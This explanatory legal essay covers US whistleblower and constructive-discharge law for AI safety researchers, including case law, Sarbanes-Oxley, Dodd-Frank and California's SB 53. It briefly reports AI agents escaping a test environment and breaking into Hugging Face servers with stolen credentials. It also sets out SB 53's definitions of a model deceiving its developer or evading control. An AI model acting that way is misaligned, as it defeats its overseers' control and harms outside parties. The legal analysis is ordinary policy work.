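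Federal courts generally do not require employees to prove that their employer intended to make them resign, because intent is difficult to prove. Lucas noted that employers rarely announce a plan to drive someone out, and in *Green*, Sotomayor refused to make employees prove that their employer had planned their resignation. There is still some case for requiring intent, since a company can hardly be said to have fired someone it hoped would stay.

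Whether a resignation counts as a dismissal is a different question from whether the employer was retaliating, as mining law shows. The federal Mine Safety and Health Act protects miners who complain about hazards or refuse dangerous work. In *Simpson v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a miner who quits over intolerably dangerous conditions need not prove that the mine's operator meant to make him resign. For example, an operator might neglect roof supports to save money while wanting everyone to keep working.

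A "retaliatory constructive discharge" happens when an operator makes a miner's job intolerable because he complained. Suppose the operator gives a miner the worst shifts and leaves him to work alone after he calls an inspector. The miner does not have to prove that the operator wanted him to quit. But he does have to show that the call was the reason for this treatment, because the statute forbids punishment for protected activity, not unpleasant treatment in general. The AI researcher would be in much the same position. She could win even if her manager hoped she would stay, but not if he had moved her for reasons unrelated to her complaint.

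### Three whistleblowers who resigned

Three cases that reached the Tenth Circuit show how these requirements apply. All three employees lost at OSHA and then won before an administrative law judge, but only one kept her win.

Andrea Brown was a director of communications at Lockheed Martin in Colorado Springs. In May 2006 a colleague told her that a vice-president was having affairs with soldiers she had met through the company's pen-pal programme, and might be spending company money on gifts, limousines and hotels. Brown understood that Lockheed billed its customers, in this case the government, for most employees' expenses, so she thought the spending could be fraud. She told a senior manager in human resources, who promised to submit the complaint anonymously.

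That December the vice-president called Brown to find out who had reported her, and Brown admitted she might have said something. Brown's performance ratings, which had been excellent, fell. The following year Lockheed reorganised her department and advertised a job with the same description as hers. When she applied, her new boss told her she was unqualified and had hurt her future by applying. The company hired someone else, and Brown lost her title, her office and the four people she supervised.

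She then had to work either from home or in a visitors' office that was also used to store supplies and donated canned food. Her boss would not let her attend a conference where she was to receive an award. Her new manager said that either she or a colleague in Houston would lose their job, but would not say more. In January 2008 she came to work and found someone else in the visitors' office, and the manager said he was looking for a cubicle for her. She had a breakdown, went on medical leave, and gave notice a month later.

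The administrative law judge ordered Lockheed to give Brown her job back and pay her lost wages, medical expenses and $75,000 for emotional harm. The Administrative Review Board agreed. In *Lockheed Martin Corporation v. Administrative Review Board* (2013), Judge Murphy upheld the decision but sent the case back so the Board could calculate what she was owed and check whether Lockheed still had a suitable job for her.

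Lockheed argued that Brown had left too early, before she knew what alternatives the company might offer. That argument had worked for other employers, including Hewlett-Packard, where a man had resigned before he had the full details of the job it was moving him to. But Lockheed could not identify any alternative that it had offered Brown. Murphy gave the most weight to the fact that the company had left Brown constantly unsure whether she would have a job and what it would be.

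Lockheed also pointed to her attempts to stay. Murphy thought these were irrelevant because the test is objective. Whether conditions are intolerable does not depend on how unhappy an employee is or how determined she is to keep her job.

David Hall was a civilian chemist at Dugway Proving Ground, where the US Army tests munitions. Between 1987 and 1997 he reported environmental and safety hazards, and some of his reports led to enforcement action against the base. He said the Army retaliated by sending him for unnecessary mental health exams, lowering his performance ratings, obstructing his work and trying to revoke the security clearance he needed for his job. He complained to the Labor Department in February 1997 and resigned that June.

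After a 57-day hearing, an administrative law judge decided that the army had constructively discharged Hall and recommended substantial damages. But the Board rejected that recommendation in 2004. It accepted that Hall's reports were protected and that the army knew about them, but not that the army had mistreated him because of them. Forty of the fifty witnesses had testified against Hall, and the Board thought the judge had believed Hall without properly explaining why he discounted their testimony.

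Much of Hall's evidence could be read in two ways. For instance, a supervisor had given instructions to "turkey farm" him, which seems to have meant giving him unimportant work. That might have been punishment for his reports or a response to his low productivity. Hall also said a commander had ordered him to report problems only through the chain of command. Other witnesses thought the commander just wanted to hear about hazards first so he could fix them.

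The Board refused to consider the army's action against Hall's security clearance. Courts and agencies generally cannot review the government's reasons for taking away a clearance unless Congress allows it. So this action, which may have been the army's most serious against him, could not count as evidence of retaliation. An AI researcher who does classified work for the government could face the same problem.

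In *Hall v. United States Department of Labor* (2007), Chief Judge Tacha upheld the Board's decision. She acknowledged that a reasonable person could have inferred retaliation, but she only had to check whether the Board had enough evidence for its view. Murphy deferred to the Board in the same way when he ruled for Brown, so Brown might well have lost in the same court if the Board had believed Lockheed's witnesses. Hall also had to prove a retaliatory motive, whereas Brown only had to show that her complaint was a contributing factor.

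In April 2013 Timothy Dietz, a manager at the chip company Cypress Semiconductor, complained about a bonus scheme under which the company withheld a tenth of some employees' pay and later paid them a bonus that depended on how their projects were going. In a June memo placed in Dietz's file, his supervisor listed three mistakes, threatened further discipline "up to and including termination", and told him to explain in writing what he had done wrong. Dietz replied that he had done nothing wrong and was leaving.

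Dietz later said he had not meant to resign. He had hoped to trigger Cypress's policy of responding quickly when valued employees gave notice, to persuade them to stay. But his supervisor took a day to reply and then invited him to a meeting without an agenda. Dietz concluded that the company was about to dismiss him, and left before the meeting.

An administrative law judge called the memo career-ending. He awarded Dietz more than $900,000 in pay and benefits, and ordered Cypress to let 3,512 shares and 2,041 stock options vest immediately. The Board agreed with him in 2016.

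The Tenth Circuit's *Dietz v. Cypress Semiconductor Corporation* (2017) overturned what Dietz had won. The judges held that he could not reasonably have thought the bonus scheme was a kind of fraud that Sarbanes-Oxley covers. Cypress had explained the scheme to staff months before first deducting any money. Since his complaint was not protected, the judges did not need to decide whether he had been forced out. A summary by the company's lawyers, also titled *Dietz v. Cypress Semiconductor Corporation*, notes that the court expressed "skepticism" that he had been. The doubt seems justified, as Dietz had received one harsh memo and never found out what the meeting was about.

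| | OSHA | Administrative law judge | Board | Tenth Circuit | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Lost | Won | Won | Won | Intolerable conditions, to which her complaint contributed |
| Hall | Lost | Won | Lost | Lost | No proof of a retaliatory motive |
| Dietz | Lost | Won | Won | Lost | Complaint not protected |

### Ultimatums, disputed resignations and ordinary ones

Brown left because her job had become unbearable. An employer can also end someone's employment by giving her an ultimatum or by announcing that she has resigned when she has not.

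If a manager says "Resign or we'll fire you", the employee may not have to prove that her working conditions were intolerable. In *Hall*, Tacha treated a forced choice between resignation and dismissal as a separate way to prove constructive discharge. This argument did not help Hall, who raised it too late and would still have needed to prove retaliation. The employee also needs evidence that the employer gave her that choice. Dietz only guessed that he was about to lose his job, and an employee who resigns on a wrong guess may give up a job she could have kept.

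Peter Klosterman, a driver for the trucking company E.J. Davies, was also the union's shop steward, so the company could not dismiss him without an arbitrator's permission. He often complained that the company's vehicles were unsafe, and the owner, Fred Vordermeier, admitted that some of these complaints were valid. On 19 December 2005 Vordermeier wrote a letter to the union arguing that it should replace Klosterman as steward, but did not send it. The next day Klosterman told Vordermeier that his truck had a flat tyre. Vordermeier refused to give him another truck and told him to drive or go home. Klosterman went home, and Vordermeier wrote to the union the same day to say that Klosterman had quit.

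In *Klosterman v. E.J. Davies, Inc.* (2010), the Administrative Review Board held that an employer who "decides to interpret an employee's actions as a quit or resignation" has dismissed the employee, unless the employee has actually resigned. Klosterman had talked about quitting before, and he did not turn up for work on the mornings after his supposed resignation. An administrative law judge thought he had given up his job voluntarily, but the Board disagreed. Under its ruling, Klosterman did not need the doctrine of constructive discharge. The Board sent the case back for the judge to decide whether his safety complaints had caused the dismissal.

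A similar dispute arose in AI in December 2020, when Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. She had co-written a paper about the risks of large language models, and Google had asked her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names from it. Gebru sent her managers a list of conditions for staying. Google said it accepted her resignation because she had said she would leave if it did not meet them. Gebru said she had not resigned but had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google fired her. The company ended her employment at once, citing an email she had sent to colleagues.

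If the Board's rule in *Klosterman* applied, much would depend on how Gebru worded her message to her managers. "I resign unless you agree" is arguably a resignation once the employer refuses. "If you can't agree, let's discuss a leaving date" sounds more like negotiation. Gebru could also have argued that Google dismissed her by making her leave earlier than she had proposed, even if she had agreed to go eventually. But she would also have needed to show that a law protected what she had said, and no court ruled on either point.

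Most people resign because they find a better job, get tired, dislike their manager or cannot in good conscience work on a product. The law treats these resignations as voluntary, even if the employer behaved badly, unless its behaviour made the job intolerable.

### The researcher's resignation

The AI researcher lost her project but kept her salary. Her manager told her she would be happier elsewhere, and she resigned a few weeks later. On those facts, she probably could not prove constructive discharge under federal or California law. Many people would have wanted to leave, but she could have asked her manager what he meant, complained to someone more senior, or given the new work a proper try.

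The answer is probably the same if her new work is also clearly worse, because she could still do it while she challenged the transfer itself.

Now suppose the company also cuts her salary from $300,000 to $240,000. This would still not be enough by itself in California, where Lucas held that a demotion with a pay cut does not amount to constructive discharge. A federal judge might find the case harder, but a 20% cut may not be the "extreme" reduction Ginsburg had in mind, particularly for someone who still earns far more than most people.

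Suppose, finally, that her manager says either she or a colleague will soon lose their job, then ignores her questions about it for two months. He also gives her desk to someone else and stops inviting her to her team's meetings. Her case now looks like Brown's, and she has a good chance of proving constructive discharge. The uncertainty matters more than the pay cut, since Murphy's decision for Brown did not depend on a pay cut.

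A much smaller change to the original facts could have the same effect. If her manager had said "Resign by Friday or we'll dismiss you" instead of suggesting that she would be happier elsewhere, she could rely on the ultimatum. If he had ordered her to commit a crime, such as destroying evidence that investigators had demanded, that single order might be enough in California. If she had said only "I can't go on like this", and the company had then closed her accounts and announced her departure, she could argue that it had fired her.

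Even the strongest version of her case could weaken if the company had offered her a comparable job on another team and she had quit without asking about it, because a court might well decide that she had a reasonable alternative. In California, she could also lose if the people mistreating her were colleagues and no supervisor knew.

### Job offers from other companies

An experienced AI researcher may be able to find another job within days. Her employer might then argue that she left because she preferred to work somewhere else, not because she was forced out. Neither *Suders* nor *Turner* settles whether outside offers matter, so the answer has to come from the reasoning behind the test.

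Having other job offers should not make it easier for an employee to prove constructive discharge. Someone with three offers might sensibly leave over a minor insult that another person would ignore, but Lucas distinguished between an employee whose employer coerced her into resigning and one for whom resigning was just "one rational option". He also asked whether the working conditions would overcome a reasonable employee's normal desire to keep earning a living, which suggests that courts should not lower the standard for someone who can easily find another job.

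Job offers from other companies should not make constructive dismissal harder to prove either, because they show very little about what it was like to work for this employer. If a company puts a researcher in a storeroom and refuses to say whether she still has a job, the treatment is no more tolerable because a rival is hiring. When courts ask whether an employee had an alternative to quitting, as they did in Brown's case, they usually mean something her own employer could have offered, such as a different post or an investigation of her complaint.

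An offer can still be important evidence of why she left. If she had been negotiating with a rival since January and her manager transferred her in March, the company could argue that she would have left anyway. That argument would be much weaker if she answered recruiters' emails only after the transfer.

A better-paid new job can also reduce what a researcher wins. If she starts it the Monday after she leaves, she may prove that her employer forced her out and still have almost no lost wages to recover. Her main financial loss might then be the unvested shares she lost by resigning.

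## Which safety complaints general US law protects

A researcher who proves that her company forced her out must also show that a law protected her complaint. Most US whistleblower laws protect reports about particular violations or hazards, not about danger in general. She may therefore have no protection for warning that a model is dangerous, even if she is sincere, well informed and turns out to be right.

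Suppose she makes one of these complaints to her manager:

- **Falsified report:** someone changed a failed test to a pass in the new model's safety report.
- **Broken policy:** the company is about to release the model without the tests that its own voluntary safety policy requires.
- **Lawful launch:** the release breaks no law or policy, but she thinks the model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

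General US law is least likely to protect warnings about a catastrophe, the safety complaints that most people would probably find most alarming.

### Hazards at work

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to AI developers as it does to other private employers. It protects complaints "under or related to this Act" (Department of Labor, *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*), and the Act is about safety at work. Under OSHA's regulation *Complaints under or related to the Act*, this includes good-faith complaints to an employer about occupational safety. A complaint to another government agency must also relate to conditions at the workplace, not only to "general public safety and health".

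An AI developer might run a biology laboratory to check whether its model gives dangerous advice. Section 11(c) protects a researcher there who complains that the laboratory's ventilation is broken, but it probably does not protect her if she complains that the model could teach a stranger to grow a pathogen, even though a pathogen could kill far more people. She could argue that a pandemic would also kill people at work, but a judge would be unlikely to accept that.

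According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act*, section 11(c) protects safety managers who report hazards, even though reporting them is part of their job. It also protects employees who complain about dangers to another company's workers. One of OSHA's examples is a toxicologist at a chemical manufacturer who complains that a label omits required information about a hazardous chemical. By the same reasoning, section 11(c) might protect an AI researcher who warns that a model her company sells to warehouses will steer robots into workers there.

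An employee may also refuse a dangerous task, but only if she reasonably fears death or serious injury, refuses in good faith, and has no reasonable alternative and no time to call an inspector. Where possible, she must also have asked her employer to fix the problem. This right might protect a worker whose boss orders her into an unsupported trench, but it would rarely protect a researcher who refuses to release a model because of harm that might come in a year.

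The researcher cannot enforce section 11(c) herself, even if she meets its 30-day deadline, because only the Secretary of Labor can sue. The Sixth Circuit held this in *Taylor v. Brighton Corp.* (1980), as did the Fifth Circuit in *George v. Aztec Rental Center* and, according to the law firm Paley Rothman, the D.C. Circuit in 2017. If the department decides not to sue, her section 11(c) claim is over. California's workplace safety law lets employees go to court themselves, but like section 11(c), it concerns hazards to workers.

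### Industries with a safety code

Nuclear, aviation and trucking employees have better protection, partly because they have more rules to cite.

| Industry | What the complaint must concern | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A violation of the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act | 180 days |
| Aviation | A violation of a Federal Aviation Administration rule or another federal law on air safety | 90 days |
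| Trucking | A violation of a safety or security rule for commercial vehicles | 180 days |

All three statutes protect complaints to an employer. Like most whistleblower laws, they require an employee to allege a violation, but most of the dangers in these industries already violate a regulation.

For example, a federal regulation forbids driving a commercial vehicle when too tired to do so safely. Ronald Melton, the lorry driver who called in tired, could rely on that rule without having to persuade anyone that a tired driver might kill someone. Similarly, a nuclear technician who reports that his team skipped a valve inspection has probably described a violation, even if he can't name the regulation.

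Congress has passed no such code for AI models. If the researcher reports that her company skipped a test for biological weapons risk, the company can reply that no federal rule requires the test.

Even in nuclear power, the law may not protect an employee who raises only a vague worry. In *Bechtel Construction Co. v. Secretary of Labor* (1995), the Eleventh Circuit protected a carpenter who had repeatedly questioned how his crew handled contaminated tools. The judges distinguished his specific concerns from general inquiries about safety.

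### Laws that protect warnings about danger

The trucking statute also allows a driver to refuse to drive, even if no rule would be broken, when he reasonably fears that a hazardous condition of the vehicle will seriously injure him or the public. He must first have asked his employer to correct the condition, and the employer must have failed to do so. Congress was therefore willing to protect an employee's judgement about danger to the public, although a mechanic can usually check whether a driver was right about a hazard such as faulty brakes.

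The National Defense Authorization Act for 2013 goes further for employees of federal contractors. It protects those who disclose evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which it lists separately from violations of law. An employee may report the danger to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, to Congress or to certain federal officials. If the company retaliates, she has three years to complain to the relevant agency's inspector general.

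The provision could matter at any AI developer that sells models to the government. The company might argue that the reported danger must relate to its government contract, but the statute does not clearly require that. No court appears to have decided whether the provision covers a warning about a frontier model.

The words "substantial and specific" are a bigger obstacle. A similar provision covers federal employees. In 2010 the Federal Circuit applied it to Teresa Chambers, a chief of the US Park Police who had said that thin patrols were endangering the public. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An AI catastrophe would be very serious, but a judge might well find it too speculative.

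Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests relaxing the contractor test in case the US government takes over the development of very powerful AI. Under her proposal, an employee would only need a reasonable belief that the disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. That would help someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely but that the risk is still far too high.

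### False statements to investors

A researcher may have better protection for reporting that her company lied about safety than for reporting that its model is unsafe. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or a breach of another federal law against defrauding shareholders. The section covers reports to a supervisor, someone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct, a federal agency or Congress.

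A false statement about AI safety can be securities fraud if the company makes it knowingly or recklessly, in connection with buying or selling shares, and if it would matter to a reasonable investor. "We are committed to safety" is probably too vague. The researcher has a much stronger case if the company's prospectus promises to test every model before release for its ability to help build biological weapons, and she knows that the company skipped the test for its main product. Investors might care because a dangerous product could lead to lawsuits, a delay or a ban.

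A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders pursue such a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company. They alleged that Alphabet had left its general warnings about privacy risks unchanged after Google discovered a privacy bug in its social network, Google+. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it warned that its models "could" escape from a test environment when one already had.

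Section 806 can also protect employees who report fraud against people other than investors. Andrea Brown, who lost her office at Lockheed Martin, had reported what she thought was fraud against the government. The Tenth Circuit rejected Lockheed's argument that reports of mail or wire fraud count only if they relate to shareholders. Under that ruling, section 806 could also cover a complaint that a public AI company emailed a customer a false safety report to win a contract.

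Timothy Dietz lost because the Tenth Circuit thought it was unreasonable for him to believe there was fraud, so it would help the researcher to explain the connection to fraud when she complains. For example, "The prospectus says we run this test, and we didn't run it" is much better than "This model is dangerous".

### Digital Realty and reports to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers employees a better remedy than Sarbanes-Oxley does. They can go straight to federal court, they usually have at least three years to do so, and they can recover twice their lost pay. A researcher earning $300,000 who was out of work for a year could recover $600,000 instead of $300,000.

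Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owned data centres, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him soon afterwards, before he had told the SEC, and he sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Somers had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

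Under the decision, a researcher who reports a problem only within her company lacks Dodd-Frank's protection, even though companies usually want employees to raise problems internally and many employees think that is the decent thing to do. To be protected, she must also report to the SEC, and SEC rules require her to do so in writing before the company retaliates. She can make both reports on the same day.

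Dodd-Frank may protect staff at private developers who report a possible securities violation to the SEC, even though section 806 does not normally cover them. Dodd-Frank does not require the employer to be a public company, and a private company can commit securities fraud when it raises money from investors.

### AI developers on the stock market

Two large stock market listings in 2026 extended section 806 to many more AI researchers. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX owns xAI, and section 806 covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in a public parent's consolidated accounts. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet,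 were already public.

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a possible listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Section 806 applies once a company has registered its shares under the relevant law or has to file regular reports with the SEC, so a confidential draft does not bring a company under it.

OpenAI's staff might instead rely on *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court extended section 806 to employees of a public company's private contractors. But it is doubtful that this helps someone whose complaint is unrelated to her employer's work for the public company.

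Once a company is listed, it must regularly publish detailed statements about its business and risks, and a researcher may know that some of them are false. But a listing does not turn every safety complaint into a fraud complaint. If the company punished someone before section 806 covered the company, a later listing does not give that person a claim.

### California's general whistleblower law

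Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is broader than any of these federal laws. It protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of any state or federal statute, or of any local, state or federal regulation. She can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She is protected even if reporting problems is part of her job. She can sue the company herself, and generally has three years to do so.

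It also makes no difference if her manager already knows about the violation. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a nightclub bartender told the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. The owner fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 can protect an employee who tells her employer something it already knows. The same rule would help a researcher who complains about a falsified report to the manager who falsified it.

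An employee has to connect her complaint to a law, and she may also have to show that someone has already broken it. Section 1102.5 protects information that "discloses a violation", which is harder to apply to warnings about the future. A separate part of the statute protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break the law, but it does not obviously help someone who only warns about it.

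A lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX may test this point. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing both companies for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on AI safety. He also alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, had rejected safety measures that Elon Musk expected the company to adopt. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

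Kim says he repeatedly warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. This wording connects his safety concerns to the law, as either claim would require. xAI could reply that he was predicting violations, not reporting them. His case would be easier if he could show that he had also told managers about a past action by Grok, the company's chatbot, that broke a particular law.

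### Public policy and aircraft parts

California's public-policy claim lets employees rely on important laws that say nothing about whistleblowers, but it has a shorter deadline of two years.

Richard Green inspected parts for a company that supplied aircraft manufacturers. He told managers several times that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection, and it later dismissed him, citing a fall in orders. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), the California Supreme Court let him sue. It held that federal air safety regulations could support his claim because Congress had authorised them to protect the public. He did not have to prove that the company had broken the law if he had reasonable grounds to suspect it.

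Green had noticed a problem much like a falsified AI test result, and the danger was mainly to people outside the company. He could cite regulations on the quality of aircraft parts, whereas James Turner, the manager at the beer distributor, lost partly because he relied on company policy. If no statute or regulation covers the missing test, an AI researcher's case may look more like Turner's.

### Telling the press or an outside evaluator

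An employee can lose protection for a complaint by taking it to the wrong person. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors told a newspaper about what they saw as problems with the company's financial controls. Boeing fired them, and the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them because the press is not on the law's list of recipients.

AI safety staff could also take complaints to the independent organisations that developers sometimes ask to test their models. Most of these laws do not mention outside evaluators, so several of the answers below are inferences from the laws' wording.

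| Law | News media | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | Protected if the subject is an unsafe workplace | Unclear |
| Nuclear statute | The Labor Department has sometimes protected it | Unclear |
| Aviation statute | Not listed | Probably only if the evaluator acts for the employer |
| Trucking statute | Unclear | Unclear |
| Federal contractor law | Not listed | Not listed |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Not protected | Arguable if the evaluator works for the company |
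| Dodd-Frank | Does not replace a report to the SEC | Does not replace a report to the SEC |
| Section 1102.5 | Not listed | Doubtful, as an evaluator is neither an agency nor an employee |
| Public-policy claim | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The problem arose in practice at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. OpenAI later fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

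Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. All three deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

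OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its interests. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

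Even if Korbak is right about the reason, section 1102.5 may not protect what he told METR. METR is not a government agency, and its staff are not OpenAI employees with authority to correct a violation. He could argue that OpenAI had effectively made METR part of its own investigation, but the section's wording weakens that argument. The section would more likely have protected him if he had given the same information to his managers or a regulator and reasonably believed that it disclosed a violation. An intrusion using stolen credentials might support that belief because federal law prohibits hacking, but it is not obvious when a company breaks that law if nobody told its software to hack anything.

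An employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a possible violation should therefore first report it to a manager or a government agency.

### The falsified report

The researcher's complaint about the changed test result has the best chance of protection, but this depends largely on who received the company's report. If the company knowingly sent false results to a federal agency, it may have committed a crime, and section 1102.5 would protect her for telling her manager. The section would probably also protect her if the company had used the report to win a customer. At a public company, she might also have a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. If the results went to investors, she could gain Dodd-Frank protection as well by writing to the SEC.

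Suppose instead that the report never left the company. A manager who lies to his own boss has not necessarily broken the law, so the researcher would have to show why she thought a violation had occurred, for example because the company had repeated the false result in public. She could then cite California's SB 53, which prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

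She should say in her emailed complaint who received the report and what they used it for, because a judge reading the email two years later will not know this, even if her manager does.

### The broken safety policy

Skipping a test that the company promised to run is a violation in the ordinary sense of the word, but it may not break any law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly this example to explain a gap in existing whistleblower protection, noting that a company may create a clear risk by releasing a model without following its own safety policy.

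SB 53 has since narrowed the gap by requiring the largest frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the skipped test is part of her employer's published framework, the researcher can report a violation of a state statute, and section 1102.5 should protect her. If the test appears only in an internal handbook, she faces the same problem Turner did.

She may have another argument if the company advertised the policy. Federal and California law prohibit businesses from deceiving consumers, and a company that tells the public it runs a test on every model may deceive them by skipping it. The argument is stronger if the company was still making the promise when it skipped the test. A company that openly changes its policy before the launch has probably deceived nobody, even if the new policy is much worse.

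### The lawful launch

If the researcher tells her manager only that the model could cause a catastrophe, most of these laws will not protect her, because she has not reported a workplace hazard, a fraud or a violation of any statute. The contractor law could protect her if her employer works for the government and her evidence is specific enough. SB 53 also protects some warnings about catastrophic risk, but only when certain employees make them.

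Protection depends on what a researcher reasonably believed and reported at the time, so her lawyer cannot later add a violation that she overlooked. There may well be one, since a company that releases a dangerous product could also have misled its investors or customers. But if she cared only about the danger, she may have written an honest email that no law protects.

### Whether the law should require a violation

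It seems perverse to protect someone who reports an altered figure but not someone who warns of mass deaths. Legislators usually regulate a technology after it has caused problems, so employees who notice a new danger early are the least likely to have a law to cite. Requiring them to cite one also favours people who can describe their concerns in legal terms. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports, as some cybersecurity proposals do.

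There are good reasons to keep the requirement, though. A company can find out what the law forbids, but it cannot know which of its lawful decisions an employee will consider catastrophic. A judge can also read a regulation to decide whether an employee had reason to think her employer had broken it. Without a regulation, the judge would have to decide whether a fear about AI was reasonable, even though experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

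Some people also think that every more capable model increases the risk of human extinction. If the law protected every objection they raised, a manager could face a lawsuit for taking an employee with this view off a launch team, even if she only wanted someone who was willing to launch the model. An employee who expected a bad review could send a safety warning the day before to gain protection.

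These objections are weaker than they look. If the law protected these warnings, a company could still release the model and replace someone who refused to do lawful work. An employee would still have to prove that the company punished her because of her warning. Employees who expect a bad review can already file fraud complaints to protect themselves, and few people think the law should stop protecting those complaints as a result.

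Legislators could also require a warning to be specific enough for other people to check, such as "The model gave working instructions for making a nerve agent in four out of ten trials." A company should not have to treat every vague remark, such as "This model is dangerous," as a potential lawsuit.

Requiring more of employees who go to the press would also make sense. A mistaken warning to a manager or a regulator may waste a few days, but one to a newspaper can expose trade secrets or show other people how to misuse the model, and the company cannot undo that. This is a fair reason to require an actual violation before the law protects a leak, but a poor reason to apply the same requirement to a researcher who has told only her boss.

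## California's AI whistleblower law and the federal bills

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, already protects some employees of frontier developers who warn about a catastrophe, even if their company has broken no law. If the researcher is one of these employees, her email about the lawful launch may have some protection.

The staff protections are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added. They apply to a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals one of two things:

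- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- the developer has violated the transparency rules in the rest of SB 53

An employee could report a breach of any of several transparency rules. A large developer must follow its published safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. An OpenAI employee who had made the same complaint to her manager would not have needed to show that the missing assessments put anyone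 in danger.

### Who counts as a covered employee

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A start-up that sells an app built on another company's model does not qualify, so SB 53 does not protect its staff.

Even at a frontier developer, an employee is covered only if she is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

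- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), causing death, injury or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to make it do so

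An employee who tests whether models can help build biological weapons is clearly covered, but many others cannot be sure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a judge could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can cause loss of property. A stricter judge might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered.

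That may be a little optimistic. A researcher who studies whether chatbots flatter their users works on AI safety in the ordinary sense, but she has no obvious responsibility for any of the four incidents. A court might still find that the law covers her, because SB 53 tells courts to interpret it liberally and "addressing" a risk could mean many things.

An employee who is unsure whether SB 53 covers her should keep any notice the company sends her about her rights. The law requires developers to inform covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year and getting an acknowledgement. A company that has written to her every year will find it awkward to argue later that she was never covered, but a notice displayed at work doesn't show whether the company considers her covered.

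### How large the danger must be

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
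- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

As the Institute for Law & AI notes, a risk to 49 people is too small to qualify. The single-incident rule could also exclude some very large harms. Suppose a model, acting alone, stole $2,000 from each of a million people over a year. The victims would lose $2 billion, but a company could argue that this was a million small thefts, not a single incident. A cyberattack that a human directs does not qualify under the second item, however much damage it does.

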